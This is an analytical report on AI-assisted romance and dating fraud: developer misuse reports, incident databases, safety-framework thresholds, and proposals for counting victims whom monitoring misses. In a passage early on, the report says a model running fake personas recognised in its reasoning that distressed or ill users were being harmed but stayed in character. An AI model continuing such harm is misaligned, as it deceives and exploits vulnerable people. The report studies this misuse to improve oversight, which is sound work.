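AI developers can examine how criminals use their products, so their reports can include victims who never complained. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas running on Anthropic's model Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

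Users had a limited number of messages and matches and could buy more with in-app coins. The studio paid real people to make the video calls that the AI could not. Its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. In a small number of sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

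This operation was far more automated than anything the insiders in Southeast Asia had described. Its audience of 25,000 people in two weeks was larger than the 23,159 confidence and romance complaints the FBI received in all of 2025. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of those people paid or how much they lost. But someone who spent a few dollars on coins may never learn that they were talking to software, and so would have no reason to complain.

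Anthropic's report covers fraud as one of seven areas of harm. It can't show how common such frauds are, because the company chose cases that were notable and novel, not typical. The report also gives no breakdown of the 25,000 people by age, income or language.

OpenAI sometimes gives more detail about the targets. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers advertised to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI "receptionist" flirted with those who replied and sent them to Telegram, where other characters pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing each victim and the sum they hoped to extract at the end.

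In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI reports this as $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time. OpenAI believes the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It can't verify the scammers' claims, because its main evidence is what they typed into its products.

The same limit applies to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes another Cambodian network. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but its total takings are unknown. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp and found records of workers' debts and fines, as well as conversations about detention and escape attempts. Developers can therefore find signs of trafficked workers, whom fraud statistics leave out.

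Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concentrates on hacking and draws partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's clients are organizations, so a household that loses its savings to fraud is unlikely to appear in the tracker. Google warns consumers about scams in separate advisories.

None of these companies can see what criminals do with AI models that run on the criminals' own computers, or what happens to a victim once a person takes over the conversation by telephone.

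### Safety frameworks and official assessments

Safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities that would lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model, are designed for much larger disasters than a single fraud. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FTC's higher estimate of Americans' losses to all fraud in 2024 was $196 billion, just short of that threshold, and AI accounted for only part of it.

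OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in that version, leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind moved closer to covering fraud in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could be used to manipulate people's beliefs and behavior. That threshold applies to harm on a severe scale, so it would be a poor fit for thousands of unrelated $500 losses. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI that can automate AI research.

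These companies still forbid fraud and ban accounts used for it. But under these thresholds, a rise in fraud would not by itself require them to hold back a model.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scams and fraud but notes that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. Because the panel reviews existing research, it can't include groups that researchers have not studied.

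In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with the interior ministry to create a criminal misuse team whose subjects include fraud. The institute's researchers also worked on the experiment in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers. Such experiments measure what AI can do to the people who take part, and online volunteers for a text study are unlikely to include many people with dementia or people who read little English.

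### Who drops out, and at which step?

The table separates what the evidence shows from what it only suggests. Most of the evidence concerns fraud in general, because nobody has compared a list of AI fraud victims with the incident databases.

| Group | Where monitors lose them | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with small losses | Before a complaint or news story | Victims report small losses less often | Small AI frauds rarely become incidents |
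| Black and Latino communities | Before a complaint, and again when records omit race | Areas where they live file fewer complaints per victim | The gap extends to AI fraud |
| Migrants and speakers of other languages | Before a complaint, or when editors search the news | Editors expect English-language reports to be over-represented | Many cases are missing |
| People with cognitive decline and no helper | Before anyone recognizes the fraud | People with dementia often went along with a staged call | Very few enter any monitor |
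| People still inside a fraud | Before they recognize it | Most people the FBI warned did not know | Developers find only some of them |
| Victims in poorer countries | When journalists or editors overlook them | Editors expect wealthy countries to be over-represented | The size of the gap |
| People whose likeness criminals used | Before a complaint, because they lost no money | Databases include doctors and politicians | Ordinary people are mostly missing |

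Small losses can enter the record when police combine them into one large case. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance fraud ring that had allegedly used voice-changing software. Prosecutors accused the ring of taking at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people, an average of about $1,400 each. The database has one record for all of these people and one for an Ontario senior whom criminals targeted in a cryptocurrency scam worth nearly $1 million, so a count of incidents gives the senior the same weight as the 20,000 combined.

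The AI Incident Database (2025) noted that a single record for a fraud ring can represent thousands of separate harms. Creating a record for each victim would be impractical, but the database's core fields don't include the number of victims.

Better reporting would solve only part of the problem for Black and Latino communities. Even if a Black victim complained, spoke to a journalist and had the case recorded in every database, the standard fields would not show the victim's race, so nobody could check whether the reporting gap had closed. It is also uncertain whether that gap applies to AI fraud.

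The editors' searches also affect who appears. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton worked backward through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and only one of those 15 is a scam. A similar search for fraud might have found more of it, and a search of Spanish-language or Tagalog news might find victims whom English-language outlets ignore.

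A migrant's case can still enter the database when a journalist reports it. One record describes a Filipino domestic worker whom criminals reportedly defrauded with a deepfake of Dubai's crown prince. But the record has no standard place for the language the criminals used or the share of the worker's savings they took, which are needed to compare this case with others.

Fraud victims with cognitive decline and no helper are probably the hardest to find. Incident databases rely on public sources, so someone has to recognize the fraud and describe it publicly. A developer could find the conversation in a scammer's account without knowing that the target had dementia. A survey interviewer might get no useful answer from the victim. This is an inference from how the monitors work, because nobody has measured how many such victims they miss.

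People who are still being deceived can't tell a journalist about the fraud, but they may appear in a developer's logs. Some victims may also wait months for an investigation because they wrongly believe they have reported the fraud. For example, OpenAI found scammers offering to recover stolen money through a copy of the FBI's complaint site, where the button for filing a complaint opened a Telegram chat with the scammers.

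The AI Incident Database includes scams in poorer countries. Its editors announced that they were expanding coverage of the Global South (AI Incident Database, 2025), and at least seven of the 27 recent scam records concern India, Indonesia, Kosovo, Mongolia or Ghana. Five of those seven titles name an impersonated public figure or broadcaster. Only two identify a victim, one of them a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a caller using a relative's voice.

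Incident records include criminals' use of someone's likeness mainly when that person is well known or has an institution to speak for them. The Medical Chamber of Slovenia publicized a doctored video in which the surgeon Erik Brecelj appeared to endorse a parasite remedy, and the chamber's notice became an incident report. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes similar misuse of doctors' and journalists' likenesses in Albania and Kosovo. A woman whose holiday photos appear in a fake dating profile usually has no such institution to speak for her and may never find out.

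### What the monitors over-represent

At least 15 of the 27 recent scam titles name public figures whose likeness criminals used. In Atherton's roundup for the previous winter, impersonation for profit, especially in investment scams, was the largest theme among 108 new incidents. Many of these frauds are advertisements that anyone might see, so they are not personalized. At least three of the 27 titles describe a call in a relative's voice.

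The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that making deepfake videos is the most common primary purpose of the AI systems in the database. Victims and journalists can recognize a deepfake of a president more easily than a love letter written by a chatbot. If officials assumed that the mix of recorded incidents matched the mix of actual crimes, they would probably spend too much on detecting fake videos and too little on detecting fraud in text conversations.

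Large losses are over-represented too. Five of the scam titles state how much one person lost, from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million. The median is about $13,000, more than ten times the median loss of about $900 that Americans over 60 reported to the FTC. Five cases are too few for a precise comparison, but journalists have an obvious reason to choose a victim who lost their life savings over one who lost $200.

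Older Americans report a large share of the money lost to fraud but are not the majority of victims, so whether they get too much attention depends on which is counted. The FTC must report to Congress on older consumers every year but studies other communities only occasionally. Accurate stories about 80-year-olds losing their retirement savings are a poor guide to the risk a 35-year-old migrant faces.

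Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a country has no incidents, but it isn't evidence of many incidents either. An empty database therefore can't confirm the prediction that poorer people will become worth targeting.

### How could monitoring include them?

Regular victim surveys would do most to measure the missing groups, because they don't depend on victims coming forward. They could cover all kinds of fraud and ask factual questions that would also suit the FBI's complaint form. The main difficulty is reaching enough victims in small groups. If 6 percent of adults lose money each year, a survey of 6,700 people would find about 400 victims. A community that makes up 5 percent of the population would supply only about 20 of them.

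Finding 100 victims would take about 1,700 interviews in that community. At an assumed $50 each, the interviews would cost roughly $85,000, plus translation. The margin of error would still be about 10 percentage points on a question that divided victims evenly. Survey teams can protect privacy by separating names from answers, and England and Wales already run a large crime survey, so the method is feasible. But it would miss people who don't know they were defrauded or can't answer questions reliably.

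Banks could provide data on more cases at a lower cost per case, because they hear of far more scams than federal agencies do. They usually know a customer's age and address, so they could send regulators monthly counts by age group, area, payment type and size of loss. Researchers could compare the counts for each area with census data, as Raval did. Small banks would need help paying for this, and regulators would have to set common definitions, because British firms judged similar claims very differently.

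Even counts can identify people. If a village has one reported victim over 80, the neighbors may guess who it is, so regulators would have to combine areas or withhold very small numbers. Banks also rarely know a victim's race or whether the criminal used AI, and their data would miss losses paid in cash.

Technology companies already share information about criminals. Google helped found the Global Signal Exchange, a clearinghouse for data on threats that cross platforms. A similar clearinghouse could collect anonymous counts of victims, with stricter rules because the information would concern people who had done nothing wrong.

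AI developers could publish a standard set of facts about each fraud operation they shut down: the estimated number of targets, their countries and languages, and the typical sum demanded. This may take little extra work, since Anthropic has already counted the users of the fake dating apps and the Indonesian scammers kept their own lists of victims. The sums, however, would be the scammers' own claims. Developers could also give police the details needed to warn people who are still being defrauded, as the FBI does for cryptocurrency victims. All of this would need legal limits, because targets never agreed to let an AI company study their private messages.

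Some victims are more likely to report fraud to an organization they already trust. The FTC could extend its reporting link for legal aid offices to migrant associations, consulates and dementia clinics. If 200 organizations each spent an hour a week on reporting, that would total about 10,400 hours a year, or roughly five full-time jobs. Migrants may fear that an agency will share their details, so these organizations should be able to submit a case without a name. The reports would show how criminals treat victims whom other sources miss, but not how many such victims there are.

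The easiest improvement would be to add fields to the incident databases for the number of victims, their age group and country, the language of the fraud and the size of the loss, with "not stated" as an option. At ten minutes a record, filling them in for the 27 scam records would have taken four and a half hours. Editors would need to keep the categories broad, since a town, an age and an exact loss can together identify an unnamed victim. The fields would describe only victims whose cases reach the database, so researchers could use them to find gaps in its coverage but not to calculate anyone's risk.

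### Does it matter whether the criminal used AI?

A fraud victim who loses $5,400 loses the same amount whether the sobbing voice came from an AI program or an actress. Critics of AI monitoring can therefore argue that governments should measure fraud properly and stop estimating AI's share, which is expensive and easy to get wrong. This argument is convincing for refunds and support. A refund rule that covered only AI fraud would require victims to prove that AI was used, which experts often can't do, and would exclude other victims who suffered just as much.

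How much of a scam AI carries out matters for deciding who should act. Anthropic could disrupt the fake dating apps by banning the accounts that ran the personas, which no bank could have done. Banning the Cambodian network from ChatGPT took away its translation and copywriting tool but left its workers, bank accounts and dating profiles in place, so police, payment firms and social media companies had more left to do.

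The share of fraud losses that involve AI limits how much developers can prevent. If AI plays a part in frauds that account for a fifth of Gallup's estimated $68 billion in annual losses, even perfect action by developers could prevent no more than about $14 billion, and less if criminals went back to writing their own messages. If the share were four-fifths, the limit would be about $54 billion, and the case for making developers pay for prevention would be much stronger. A general fraud survey that included a few factual questions about voices, video and messages could help to estimate the share, while still counting every loss whatever the answers were.
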